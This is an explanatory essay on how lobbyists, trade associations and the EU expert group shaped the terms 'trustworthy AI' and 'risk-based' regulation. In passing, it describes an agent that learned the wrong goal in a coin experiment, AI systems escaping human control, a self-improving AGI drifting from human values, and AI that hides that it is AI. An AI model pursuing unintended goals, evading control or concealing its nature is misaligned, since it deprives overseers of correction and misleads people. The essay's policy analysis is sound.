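# How Public Relations Firms, Trade Associations and Sponsored Events Shaped the Language of Responsible AI

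## What the terms mean and who carries them into policy

Since about 2018, governments have been writing strategies, principles and laws for artificial intelligence, and many of them use the same few phrases. They want AI to be "trustworthy" or "responsible", and they prefer "risk-based" rules. Companies that build or sell AI also use these phrases, as do the trade associations, public relations firms, policy centres and conference organisers that work for them. This overlap raises the suspicion that those organisations put the words into policy, and that the words drew attention away from the worst harms AI might cause. Both suspicions are hard to test, partly because most of the phrases have an everyday sense as well as a technical one, and speakers switch between them.

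### Four adjectives

In *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, Stix (2022) compared the labels policymakers use for the AI they hope to encourage and noted that different groups coined and promoted each one. "Ethical AI", one of the oldest, means AI in line with our moral values, and people who use the term seldom have to say which values they mean.

The term "beneficial AI" came more from researchers than from governments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, promoted it through a conference at Asilomar in California, and 5,720 people signed the resulting principles. At first the phrase referred to technical research on AI safety and to the long-term future. Later users broadened it to include almost any AI that benefits society.

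"Responsible AI" usually describes how people and companies design, test and deploy their systems. Stix suspects that industry likes the term because it sounds more precise than talk of ethics, though that is a guess.

"Trustworthy AI" is the term with a real definition. The High-Level Expert Group on AI ("the EU expert group"), whose 52 members the European Commission appointed in 2018, defined it in the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Each of the three is necessary and none is enough alone, according to the AI Standards Hub's short summary of the guidelines. The definition is supported by seven requirements. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must be safe and technically robust, protect personal data, be transparent in how it works, treat different groups fairly, benefit society and the environment, and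 leave somebody answerable for the results. None of the seven headings names catastrophic risk, though oversight and robustness come close to it.

No law limits what a company can call trustworthy, as Stix points out, and many later policy documents adopted the phrase without the requirements attached to it. This leaves room for ethics washing, or using talk of ethics to look responsible while delaying or avoiding binding rules.

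### Rules that look at uses, dangers that lie in abilities

A risk-based approach to regulation imposes duties that increase with the estimated risk. The best-known example is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that "risk" in the Act combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be.

The European Commission lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, makers of such software will have to assess and reduce its risks, use good data to limit discrimination, log its activity, document how it works and arrange for human oversight, all before they put it on the market. A spam filter counts as minimal risk, and the Act adds no rules for it. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. The tier depends on how a product is used, so a CV sorter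 and a spam filter built on the same large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text) would still fall into different tiers.

Catastrophic risk fits this scheme badly. The term means the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale. People might misuse AI to build weapons, or humans might lose control of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems running outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be very costly or perhaps impossible. This becomes more likely if alignment fails. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, because it had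 learned to reach that place rather than to collect the coin. Alignment is not quite the same as control, because good enough safeguards might contain even a misaligned system, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

Suppose a model sold for answering customers' emails can also give a novice real help with a biological weapon. A regulator who reads only the list of intended uses would miss this ability, which anyone who gets around the safeguards or steals the model could use. A sufficiently capable model might also do harm before it has any commercial use, while its developer is still training or testing it. The risk is also hard to calculate because nobody has a dependable probability for it. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity.

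The EU's lawmakers provided for this in a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, regardless of the model's intended use. *Recital 110*, in the Act's preamble, ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities and reach. The dangers it lists include control problems "relating to alignment with human intent", as well as weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation.

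A law described as risk-based can cover catastrophic risk if it has a trigger based on what a model can do. Purists object that risk-based rules should regulate applications and stay neutral about the underlying technology, and that a general-purpose model has no single application to regulate. Someone who calls for "risk-based rules" may therefore mean only that duties should be proportionate to risk, or may mean that lawmakers should not regulate general-purpose models.

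"Systemic risk" also has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of AI on jobs and human autonomy, and classify loss of control under "malfunctions". Anyone who counts how often policy documents mention systemic risk has to check which sense each document uses.

Experts disagree about how real catastrophic risk from AI is, which partly determines how much it matters if policymakers neglected it. Some find human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Risto Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. It is also based on systems from mid-2025 or earlier, which newer models have since overtaken. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the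 cautious grade does not come from someone inclined to dismiss the danger.

### Who carries the words

A communications intermediary is an organisation that carries a client's, member's or sponsor's message to policymakers. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) uses the term more narrowly, for an organisation that has a contract with its client. The agreement governs the Union's lobbying register, a public record in which organisations declare whom they lobby for, on what, and at what cost. Its narrower definition covers a public relations firm on a retainer but generally not a trade association that speaks for its dues-paying members. Such an association still lobbies and can register in its own name.

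Four kinds of intermediary matter most here. Their usual arrangements look like this:

| Kind | Who pays, and how | What it typically produces |
|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Member companies, through yearly dues | Position papers, replies to consultations, model wording for amendments |
| Public relations or public affairs firm | A client, through a retainer or a project fee | Polls, op-eds, campaigns, meetings with officials |
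| Industry-funded policy centre | Companies and sometimes foundations, through donations or grants | Research reports, expert testimony, model wording for laws |
| Event organiser | Sponsors, exhibitors and ticket buyers | Panels, keynote speeches, private round tables |

A position paper states what an organisation wants from a law. Model wording is text that a lawmaker can paste into a draft law. An op-ed is an opinion article by an outside contributor, and its readers may not learn who helped to write it. A company's own policy team speaks directly for its employer, so it is not an intermediary, though it often hires one.

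The European Union treats nearly all of this as lobbying when the aim is to influence its institutions. Its agreement on lobbying covers events, communication campaigns, position papers, amendments, opinion polls, open letters and commissioned research, and the preamble mentions influence through sponsorship.

In a hypothetical case, a company wants parliament to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves. It pays a public relations firm to poll people on whether they favour "risk-based rules", and most say yes because the alternative sounds foolish. The company's trade association cites the result in a position paper and attaches an amendment. The company also buys a conference sponsorship that includes a seat on a panel beside the official who is drafting the law. A fellow at a policy centre that the company funds then writes an op-ed. The official has now come across the phrase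 in a poll, a position paper, a panel and an op-ed, all backed by the same company's money.

An organisation's type is a poor guide to whose message it carries. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) sorted publishers of AI policy papers into think tanks and academia, civil society and associations, and industry and consultancies, which put Amnesty International in the same group as the Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare. Who funds and instructs an organisation matters more here than its label. Its methods do not reveal who is paying either, since campaigners who worry about catastrophic risk also publish polls and open letters.

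There are general reasons to expect intermediaries to have some effect. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses regulatory capture, the process by which special interests shape what the state does. Capture is more likely where technology changes fast, industry knows far more than its regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of AI. These conditions make influence likely, but they cannot show that it produced any particular sentence in a law.

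### Four links

The full accusation is that intermediaries planted a vocabulary in AI policy and that this vocabulary pushed catastrophic risk aside. It contains four claims that need different evidence.

Origin means who coined a phrase, which dated documents and drafters' memories can establish. If industry helped coin "trustworthy AI" in its defined sense, it would have done so within the EU expert group or through the texts its members drew on.

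Event programmes, position papers and entries in lobbying registers are evidence of carriage, meaning who spread the phrase. An intermediary that did not invent the phrase can still change what most people take it to mean by repeatedly using a public body's wording without the definition.

A phrase is adopted when somebody writes it into policy. The useful evidence of this is in successive drafts, tabled amendments and records of meetings. The effect of a phrase depends on where it appears, since "trustworthy" in a preamble may oblige nobody to do anything, while a use-based definition of "high-risk" determines who has duties.

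Crowding out means that one concern gets less attention, or weaker rules, because another has taken its place. The supposed mechanism is framing, the choice of words that make some features of a problem prominent and others easy to miss. "Trustworthy AI", for instance, directs attention to a product's qualities and its users' confidence, so a reader could be slow to ask whether anyone should build the product. Discourse analysis, the systematic study of how texts define problems, assign roles and leave things out, can show that a concern is missing but cannot easily show why. Crowding out is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The missing concern may have had little support to begin with. Attention may not be a fixed quantity either, and interest in AI of any kind could increase attention to both concerns.

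Either claim could also be true without the other. Officials might have coined and adopted a phrase without outside help, and it might still have displaced discussion of catastrophic risk. Or intermediaries might have spread the phrase widely without displacing any other topic.

### Why similar wording proves little

If a ministry's strategy and a trade association's position paper both call for "a risk-based approach to trustworthy AI", the association may have persuaded the ministry, but several more ordinary explanations fit equally well.

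Both may have read the same texts and arrived at similar language without either copying the other. Stix observes that nearly all the ethics guidelines of the period covered similar topics, because their writers drew on similar texts and reached similar conclusions.

Officials may have had their own reasons for wanting this language. The EU's treaties require its laws to go no further than their aims demand, and sorting AI uses into tiers of risk is a natural way to meet that test. The tiers also let a regulator with few staff concentrate on the worst cases. "Trustworthy" appeals to a government that hopes people will use AI, and the European Commission says it wants the AI Act and its companion policies to strengthen uptake and investment.

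Governments also copy each other. Stix describes policymakers who had to say something about AI quickly and found it attractive to align with others in the same position. Scholars call it the "Brussels effect" when a government outside the EU copies an EU law. Stix sees signs of it in Canada's draft AI law of 2022, which took a risk-based approach much like the EU's. The word "trustworthy" spread through US policy documents after the EU expert group published its first draft, but Stix could not say whether the Americans took the word from Europe or chose it independently.

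Matching language can also come from the ministry's influence on a trade association, since an association that wants a hearing has good reason to adopt the ministry's favourite words.

Some evidence can separate these explanations. Dates rule out any explanation in which the supposed source came later. A change of position soon after a meeting is stronger evidence of influence than a position the official had held for years. The rarity of the shared wording matters most. Shared use of "risk-based" is very weak evidence, since so many people would have written it anyway, but an odd exemption that appears in an association's amendment and then word for word in the law is hard to explain by the drafters having read the same sources. The explanations can still overlap. One government may copy another's text because an association with offices in both Brussels and Washington passed it on.

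## Accounts by insiders: how an EU expert group wrote "trustworthy AI"

The EU expert group wrote the definition of "trustworthy AI" that many later documents borrowed or ignored. Several people who took part have publicly described how it was written. They mostly agree on what was cut between the early drafts and the final guidelines, but disagree about who cut it and how much it mattered.

### Who sat in the group

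The European Commission set up the group in June 2018 and asked it for two reports, one giving ethical guidance to people who build and use AI and the other recommending policies and investments to governments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives the organisers' account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The members had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to finish them, and some members heavily criticised this timetable. They met nine times, published the draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments and published the final version on 8 April 2019.

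The group's best-known critic is one of its own members, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented Europe's universities. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and noted that only four of the 52 were philosophers. In *No red lines*, a news report based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from industry, half the group, because they included people from lobbying associations. If both counts are right, Metzinger must have counted the three additional people under universities or civil society.

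Some companies were in effect represented more than once. Klöver and Fanta counted three voices for the German software firm SAP: its own AI expert, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

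Smuha answers that companies had to be included because they would be the ones applying the voluntary guidelines. The rules also required the group to adopt its texts by consensus and to vote only if that failed, so no camp could impose its views. But a consensus rule also helps a camp keep out wording it dislikes, and the complaints about industry are about deletions. All 52 members signed the result, and none attached a dissenting opinion, though each had the right to. Their signatures prove little, given the first-page disclaimer that members did not necessarily agree with every statement.

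### The red lines

Metzinger and an industry member, Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, originally had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that they held workshops and came up with several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

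Other industry members then pushed to remove the phrase from the whole document, according to Metzinger. Pachl singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, an alliance of national trade associations and 65 large companies, including Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Pachl said Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that the text presented AI favorably and that "red lines" disappeared from it. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. DigitalEurope is a typical communications intermediary, so Pachl's account, if correct, is direct testimony that an intermediary changed the language of the guidelines.

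Freshfields, a law firm that took part in workshops around the group's work, noted in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* that an earlier, leaked draft contained "Red Lines for the application of AI", a list of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the December draft, the corresponding section discussed "critical concerns" instead. This change came before the public consultation opened, so the 500 comments cannot explain it. Somebody inside the group wanted it, or possibly somebody among the Commission staff who helped with the drafting.

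Although the phrase was gone, all four of Metzinger's examples appear among the critical concerns in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). In a note, the group's members admitted that they could not agree on how worrying these were. The draft is firmer in some places than in others. In the chapter on rights, the members wrote that governments should never score citizens systematically. A few pages later, they asked only that scoring within a limited area of life follow a transparent procedure, ideally with a way to opt out. On autonomous weapons, they warned of an uncontrollable arms race and supported the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position, but added that such weapons might also spare some civilians.

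Metzinger overstated the case when he told Klöver and Fanta that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. In a passage that Smuha quotes, the group wrote that certain rights "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and gave human dignity as an example. It added that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, nobody should go ahead with the system in that form. Metzinger had acknowledged on the slides that such situations can arise. But his complaint is sound for concrete uses, because a company wondering whether it could build a citizen-scoring system would find a concern to consider in the guidelines, whereas the red lines would have ruled the system out.

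Gry Hasselbalch, another member and a co-founder of the Danish organisation DataEthics.eu, was less troubled by this. In *A human centric approach to AI*, a post from the day of publication, Hasselbalch called the negotiation a success overall and described the public picture of industry against civil society as very simplistic, because each side had competing interests within it. Hasselbalch agreed that the critical concerns had ended up in very general terms, but thought that mass scoring and autonomous weapons needed more than an ethics guideline and that the group should be specific about them in its second report.

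That report, published in June 2019, did go further. The group called on governments to explore binding rules on the critical concerns, and to consider compulsory traceability, audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. In April 2021, the Commission brought back most of the red lines in its proposal for the AI Act. The proposal prohibited social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It also required providers to make sure people knew when they were dealing with a machine. It did not cover autonomous weapons, because it excluded military AI.

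However much industry succeeded in shaping the guidelines, it did not keep prohibitions out of the draft law. Its success may have delayed the law, though. The group had interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines, and Klöver and Fanta remark that the delay suited DigitalEurope and its members. Nobody can say whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner without the ethics exercise.

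Metzinger and Pachl both lost the argument they describe, and Metzinger had drafted the list. Pachl also shared responsibility with Bonefeld-Dahl for the proposals on regulation that came next, and so had a reason to complain about a negotiating partner in public. But Metzinger told an audience at the Parliament on 19 March, nearly three weeks before the guidelines appeared, that the red lines had been dropped, so he did not construct the complaint afterwards. The leaked draft confirms that a list existed. The deletion is almost certain and industry's part in it is likely, but the only evidence given for Bonefeld-Dahl's leading role is Pachl's account.

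### The long-term risks

The December draft also had a short section on "potential longer-term concerns", which bears more directly on catastrophic risk. The members conceded that all existing AI was specialised and that the scenarios might be very unlikely, but argued that the harm could be very high. Their examples included artificial consciousness, meaning AI with experiences of its own, which might bring large amounts of suffering into the world. They also included artificial moral agents, which would make their own moral judgments and act on them, and so could make it hard to keep humans responsible.

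The third example was artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. An AGI is a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can. According to a footnote in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's draft, such a system could develop a more powerful successor, which could develop another, and so on. Even if its designers had carefully built human values into the first version, they could not be sure that those values would last through such a complex process, and the system "might lose alignment with human values". The members concluded that it was worth investing resources in reducing the uncertainty about such risks.

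Consciousness and moral agency are largely separate topics, but the footnote on AGI describes the alignment problem. The document containing it was already titled *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

The final guidelines kept a paragraph on longer-term concerns and recommended assessing them regularly. They moved the examples to a footnote, where the group added that many people considered them unrealistic, and dropped the explanation of how a system might drift away from its designers' aims. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstated the loss when they wrote that the section had "disappeared completely", with only a hint left in a footnote.

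The reported pressure came from two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Klöver and Fanta write that both threatened to leave the group if the concerns remained in the document, but they do not name their source or quote either academic. A walkout would have been embarrassing because the draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project whose 2018 paper had Floridi as its first author and Dignum as a co-author.

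Smuha does not mention a threat, but otherwise supports this account. No other point caused so much discussion, and the members were still debating it in the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they split over whether to include AGI and artificial moral agents, and the dividing lines often "did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". People who commented on the draft were just as divided. Smuha had run the process and had a reason to play down any contest between industry and everyone else. Klöver and Fanta were inclined to stress one, since their article is about industry's influence, yet they named two academics when discussing this deletion. Because the sources agree despite these opposite leanings, the evidence is fairly solid that the dispute did not simply set industry against everyone else.

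Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had recently wanted to join an ethics board at Google. But his doubts about truly intelligent machines are poor evidence of Google's influence, because he had published them years earlier. *Should We Be Afraid of AI?* (2016) argued that such machines were logically possible but utterly implausible.

Metzinger regretted the cut. He told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely but that the group should not have ignored them. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about risks from advanced AI, had worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines late in the process, but none of them reached the final version. Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment the day after publication, and his general view that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time. But neither of them named an industry member as the person who had the long-term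 passage cut.

One intermediary, the Center for Data Innovation (2019), did press in a similar direction from outside. It is a technology-policy think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies. In its comments on the draft, it complained about the document's negative tone in general. It argued that students would avoid careers in AI if policymakers demonised the people who develop it, and that the guidelines should "not encourage alarmists to delay progress". The members had received comments that the draft was too gloomy and others that it was too rosy, so one more complaint about tone is unlikely to have decided the matter.

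These accounts fit poorly with the claim of crowding out. This is the clearest case of a text about catastrophic risk being shortened during the making of "trustworthy AI", and the named opponents are AI ethics scholars who thought the scenarios far-fetched. The vocabulary does not seem to have caused the cuts either. The December draft had the phrase in its title and the alignment problem in a footnote, and its drafters evidently saw no conflict between them. Supporters of the long-term passage lost an open argument about whether such machines were realistic. Crowding out may still have happened in a subtler way, if an agenda about products and user trust made AGI look out of place to people who might otherwise have tolerated a page on it, but none of the members' accounts describes this.

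### Did industry invent the term?

Metzinger's most quoted attack is on the phrase "trustworthy AI" itself. In an April 2019 op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the idea "conceptual nonsense" and its story a decoration for a large investment strategy. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, quotes a stronger line from the same op-ed, in which Metzinger calls the story "a marketing narrative invented by industry".

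There is little evidence that industry invented the term "trustworthy AI". Freiman tried to trace its origin and could not, though worldwide searches for it rose sharply with the group's December draft. Hasselbalch writes that the group was still using "Trusted AI" in September 2018, and recounts in a note in *Culture by design* that the title later changed to "Trustworthy AI" at Hasselbalch's own suggestion. The argument was that people should not simply trust AI, and that its makers had to build in reasons to trust it. Hasselbalch has an interest in claiming the credit, but the group's 51 other members could have disputed this account. It remains unclear who first proposed "Trusted AI", and it could have been a company.

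AI4People had distilled the principles under the title "trustworthy AI" from six earlier sets. Only one of these, the tenets of the Partnership on AI, came from a body that large technology companies had founded. The others included the Asilomar principles, which express concern for the long-term future.

Metzinger has a better case on marketing. The members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in their draft that they wanted to use ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI", and that trust would make people more willing to adopt the technology. But the brand they had in mind was Europe's. Metzinger later explained the reasoning in an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021). He said Europe had already lost much of the technological race to the United States and China, so ethically trustworthy technology might give it something distinctive to sell. He called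 the basic European idea exactly right. The Commission and many companies wanted the same thing for their own reasons, which makes it hard to say who influenced whom.

Metzinger calls "trustworthy AI" nonsense because he holds that only people can be trustworthy, and that a dishonest government with reliable AI will merely do wrong more effectively. Many philosophers of trust would agree, because they distinguish trusting a person, who can betray you, from relying on a thing, which can only fail. Some of the philosophers Freiman surveys prefer the term "reliable AI". Others object that people also trust guide dogs and institutions. In the final guidelines, the group tried to answer the charge of nonsense by explaining that trustworthiness covers everyone who builds, deploys and uses a system, as well as the system itself. By that definition, the dishonest government's AI would not be trustworthy,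 but the guidelines are voluntary and would not stop the government from using it.

The main reply to Metzinger is that the group gave the phrase real content, and added more between December and April. The draft had defined trustworthy AI by two components, an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. Commenters objected that the first component blurred law and ethics, which could make obeying the law look optional. The members set up a small legal task force to review the text, and they split the component into separate tests, "lawful" and "ethical". They also reduced five principles to four, dropping "do good" after another dispute that did not follow stakeholder lines, and reduced ten requirements to seven, each with questions for developers to work through. Metzinger himself thought the result was the best text of its kind in the world.

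However, none of that detail is binding. Pachl said voluntary guidelines were far too little, and Metzinger wanted binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate rules. The detail is evidence against the charge that the term was empty in April 2019, but it doesn't remove the suspicion that companies could later profit from the name alone.

By 2020 the ethicists' complaint had shifted towards the Commission. Metzinger and a fellow member of the group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, were disappointed by the Commission's White Paper on AI, published that February as a step towards legislation. The Commission had failed to listen to its own experts, according to the summary above their Tagesspiegel Background article, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. Freiman quotes them as concluding that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". If they are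 right, a public body used ethicists as decoration for its own purposes, whether or not industry encouraged it.

### Interviews about influence on US policy

The insiders' accounts so far all concern one group in Brussels. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) collected testimony more systematically in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewing 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in US policy on general-purpose AI. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how.

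Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems policymakers discuss, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Thirteen experts brought up advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying. Ten named academic capture, where industry's money or jobs shape what researchers work on and conclude, and nine named information management, or control over what information reaches officials. Seven mentioned officials' deference to people of high status, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others.

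Nearly all the experts mentioned agenda-setting, which matters because it is close to framing. The last of the feared outcomes is also compatible with crowding out. But the figures count how many people mentioned a channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The 17 experts' answers are also not fully independent, because they move in the same circles and read the same news. An expert may also name agenda-setting because it is easy to suspect and hard to rule out.

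Academic capture is the channel through which companies could in principle have influenced the deletion of the long-term passage in Brussels. Testing this would require funding records and correspondence, which the published accounts of the dispute do not contain.

In their memoirs of the expert group, Metzinger and Pachl can name the phrase, the people and roughly the moment, but both were on the losing side, and the person they accuse most directly has not given an account. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed share no single grievance, but they describe general patterns, which cannot establish who removed a particular line from a draft.

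## Dated documents: how the phrases spread between governments

The members of the EU expert group can describe how they wrote one document. Their central phrase later appeared in orders, declarations and technical standards from many other bodies, and nearly all of these documents are public and dated. The dates can rule out some sources for an official's choice of words and make others more likely, but they cannot show why the official chose them.

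### "Trustworthy AI" after December 2018

Stix compared US policy documents from before and after December 2018, when the expert group released its draft guidelines. The earlier documents included three government reports from 2016, a bill from 2017 and notes from the first meeting of a White House committee on AI in June 2018. None of them contained "trustworthy AI" or a variant of it, but several documents from 2019 and 2020 did. The clearest comparison is between two editions of the national research plan for AI, because the phrase is missing from the 2016 edition and appears in the 2019 update.

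Stix calls this review preliminary, and it covers fewer than twenty documents. Two of them came out after the final guidelines and still did without the phrase. The main steps, in order, were these:

| Date | Document | Use of the phrase | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | EU expert group's draft | In the title | Ethical purpose and technical robustness |
| February 2019 | US executive order on leadership in AI | "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems" | None |
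| April 2019 | EU expert group's final guidelines | In the title | Lawful, ethical and robust |
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI | "adoption of trustworthy AI in society" | Overlaps with many of the EU's requirements |
| June 2019 | G20 ministerial statement | "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" | None; refers to the OECD |
| 2020 | ISO/IEC technical report | "Trustworthiness" in the title | Overlaps with at least one EU requirement |
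| December 2020 | US executive order on federal use of AI | In the title | None |
| September 2021 | EU-US Trade and Technology Council statement | A shared commitment to "trustworthy AI" | None; refers to the OECD |

Some of the phrases probably spread within the US government. The president's order of February 2019 called for "technical standards and related tools" to support reliable, robust and trustworthy systems. Later that year, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a plan with "Technical Standards and Related Tools" in its title and the same three adjectives, in the same sequence, in its text. NIST's staff had evidently read the order, so they didn't need to take the word "trustworthy" from Brussels.

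It is unclear where the order's drafters found the word "trustworthy". They could not have taken it from the OECD or G20 texts, which did not exist yet. They could have read the EU draft, which was two months old, but "trustworthy" is also an ordinary English word that suits a document about standards. Stix leaves the question open for a related reason, which is that so many similar-sounding terms were in circulation.

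The later steps are easier to connect because the documents refer to one another. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its recommendation about six weeks after the EU expert group finished, and more than 35 countries signed it. A month later, the G20's ministers took their principles from the OECD. When the EU and the United States set up their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy, they cited their support for the OECD text as proof of their commitment to trustworthy AI.

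Governments inside the EU also picked up the concept, including Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands. This is less surprising, since the EU had asked its members to coordinate their AI strategies and many had yet to write one. In its 2021 ethical norms, China's science ministry called for "controllability and trustworthiness" but did not mention the EU's work.

The technical report came from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Stix takes it as a sign that standards committees were adopting European terms to prepare for the AI Act. The dates make this possible but don't prove it. The Commission had been talking about legislation since early 2020, but it did not propose the Act until April 2021, so the committee cannot have followed its articles. Companies supply many of the experts who write such standards, so this is the step where industry most obviously took part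 in the drafting.

### How the definition dropped away

The phrase "trustworthy AI" quickly lost its specific meaning. Two months after the expert group had defined it by three tests and seven requirements, the G20 ministers endorsed it in their statement without defining it. They referred to the OECD's recommendation, which includes much of the expert group's definition but not all of it. A group that includes the United States, China and Russia can agree more easily on an undefined phrase.

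The US executive order of December 2020 has "trustworthy" in its title and tells federal agencies how to promote such AI. Stix found no definition of the term in the order and no reference to the EU's. A company or agency could not use the order to check whether its system met the European tests.

The EU helped loosen the meaning of its own term when it signed the US-EU Trade and Technology Council's statement, which refers to the OECD but leaves out the EU guidelines. The likely reason for the omission is diplomatic, since the Americans had endorsed the OECD text and had no part in the European one.

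The idea that survived the copying was that trustworthiness could be a commercial advantage. The OECD wanted to make it "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", and the Commission had also hoped that Europe would become known for safe and reliable products. So governments had a reason to like the phrase even if nobody lobbied them.

Nearly every document in the chain comes from a government or a body that governments set up, and several cite the one before it. This is good evidence that governments themselves did much to spread the phrases, but weaker evidence that industry did little, because declarations list the countries that signed them and seldom the people who drafted them.

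### "Risk-based" rules before AI

"Risk-based" has a much longer official history, as a way for regulators to ration their effort. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that regulators who take this approach may have quite different aims: to eliminate a risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or to balance the reduction against the cost. The AI Act falls into the last category. It is therefore hard to tell from the label alone how strict a law will be.

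In EU digital law, the idea goes back at least to the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Falque-Pierrotin (2014), who chaired the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, sent the US State Department a statement in which the authorities said the approach was "not a new concept". The directive already required more protection for sensitive data, such as health records, and required authorities to check especially risky processing before it began.

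The authorities issued this statement while the EU was negotiating its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because they thought people were "increasingly and wrongly" presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to established rights. In their view, a firm that handles harmless data may need less paperwork, but its customers have the same rights as any other firm's.

The people they had in mind probably included lobbyists. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, obtained the letters that organisations had sent the Dutch government about the regulation. Its *The lobby-tomy 7* (2016) identified the Centre for Information Policy Leadership as one of the main promoters of the phrase. The centre is a think tank that "leading companies" and a law firm founded in 2001, according to its own press release (2021). Technology firms, banks, the hospitality industry and even the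 Dutch royal academy of sciences supported the same approach.

These organisations joined a debate that had already begun. The centre launched its project on the risk-based approach in January 2014. Five months earlier, the trade association DigitalEurope (2013) had emailed a Dutch official a paper on the subject. The paper opened by noting that the governments' negotiators had already "widely debated" the idea, and it quoted the EU's data protection supervisor in support. The association added a list of consequences: the law should not prescribe any particular type of risk assessment, firms should report only serious data breaches, and companies were "in the best position to evaluate the risks" of their own processing.

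In a November 2014 paper, the centre praised risk management as, in the authorities' words, a "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance". The authorities had used those words in a sentence complaining that others were misrepresenting the approach. The centre left out the complaint, although it did agree that managing risk "does not alter rights or obligations". The Dutch government released the paper in a file that opens with VSNU's *negatieve gevolgen General Data Protection Regulation voor wetenschappelijk onderzoek* (2014), a letter from Dutch universities about medical and other research.

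Officials had the idea of a risk-based approach first. Intermediaries then repeated it, pressed for a more lenient reading and cited the officials as their authority. They still do this. GSMA's *Industry coalition calls for the reaffirmation of the GDPR's risk-based approach* (2024) reports that in July 2024, 23 trade associations called for a "paradigm shift" to restore the approach as the GDPR's guiding principle. BusinessEurope's *Making the General Data Protection Regulation more effective* (2026) asks lawmakers to make the regulation "truly risk-based" and also asks for easier access to data for developing AI.

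### From a German pyramid to the AI Act

The tiers of the AI Act have a close precursor in Berlin. BfDI's *Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019) records that a commission advising the German government delivered its recommendations on 23 October 2019. BfDI, the office of the federal data protection commissioner, called the commission's method "risk-adapted", with more conditions for systems that could do more damage. Slides from IRDT (2021), a digital law institute in Trier, show the scheme as a "criticality pyramid". Most algorithmic systems are at the bottom and need no special rules, while those with an unacceptable potential for harm face a ban.

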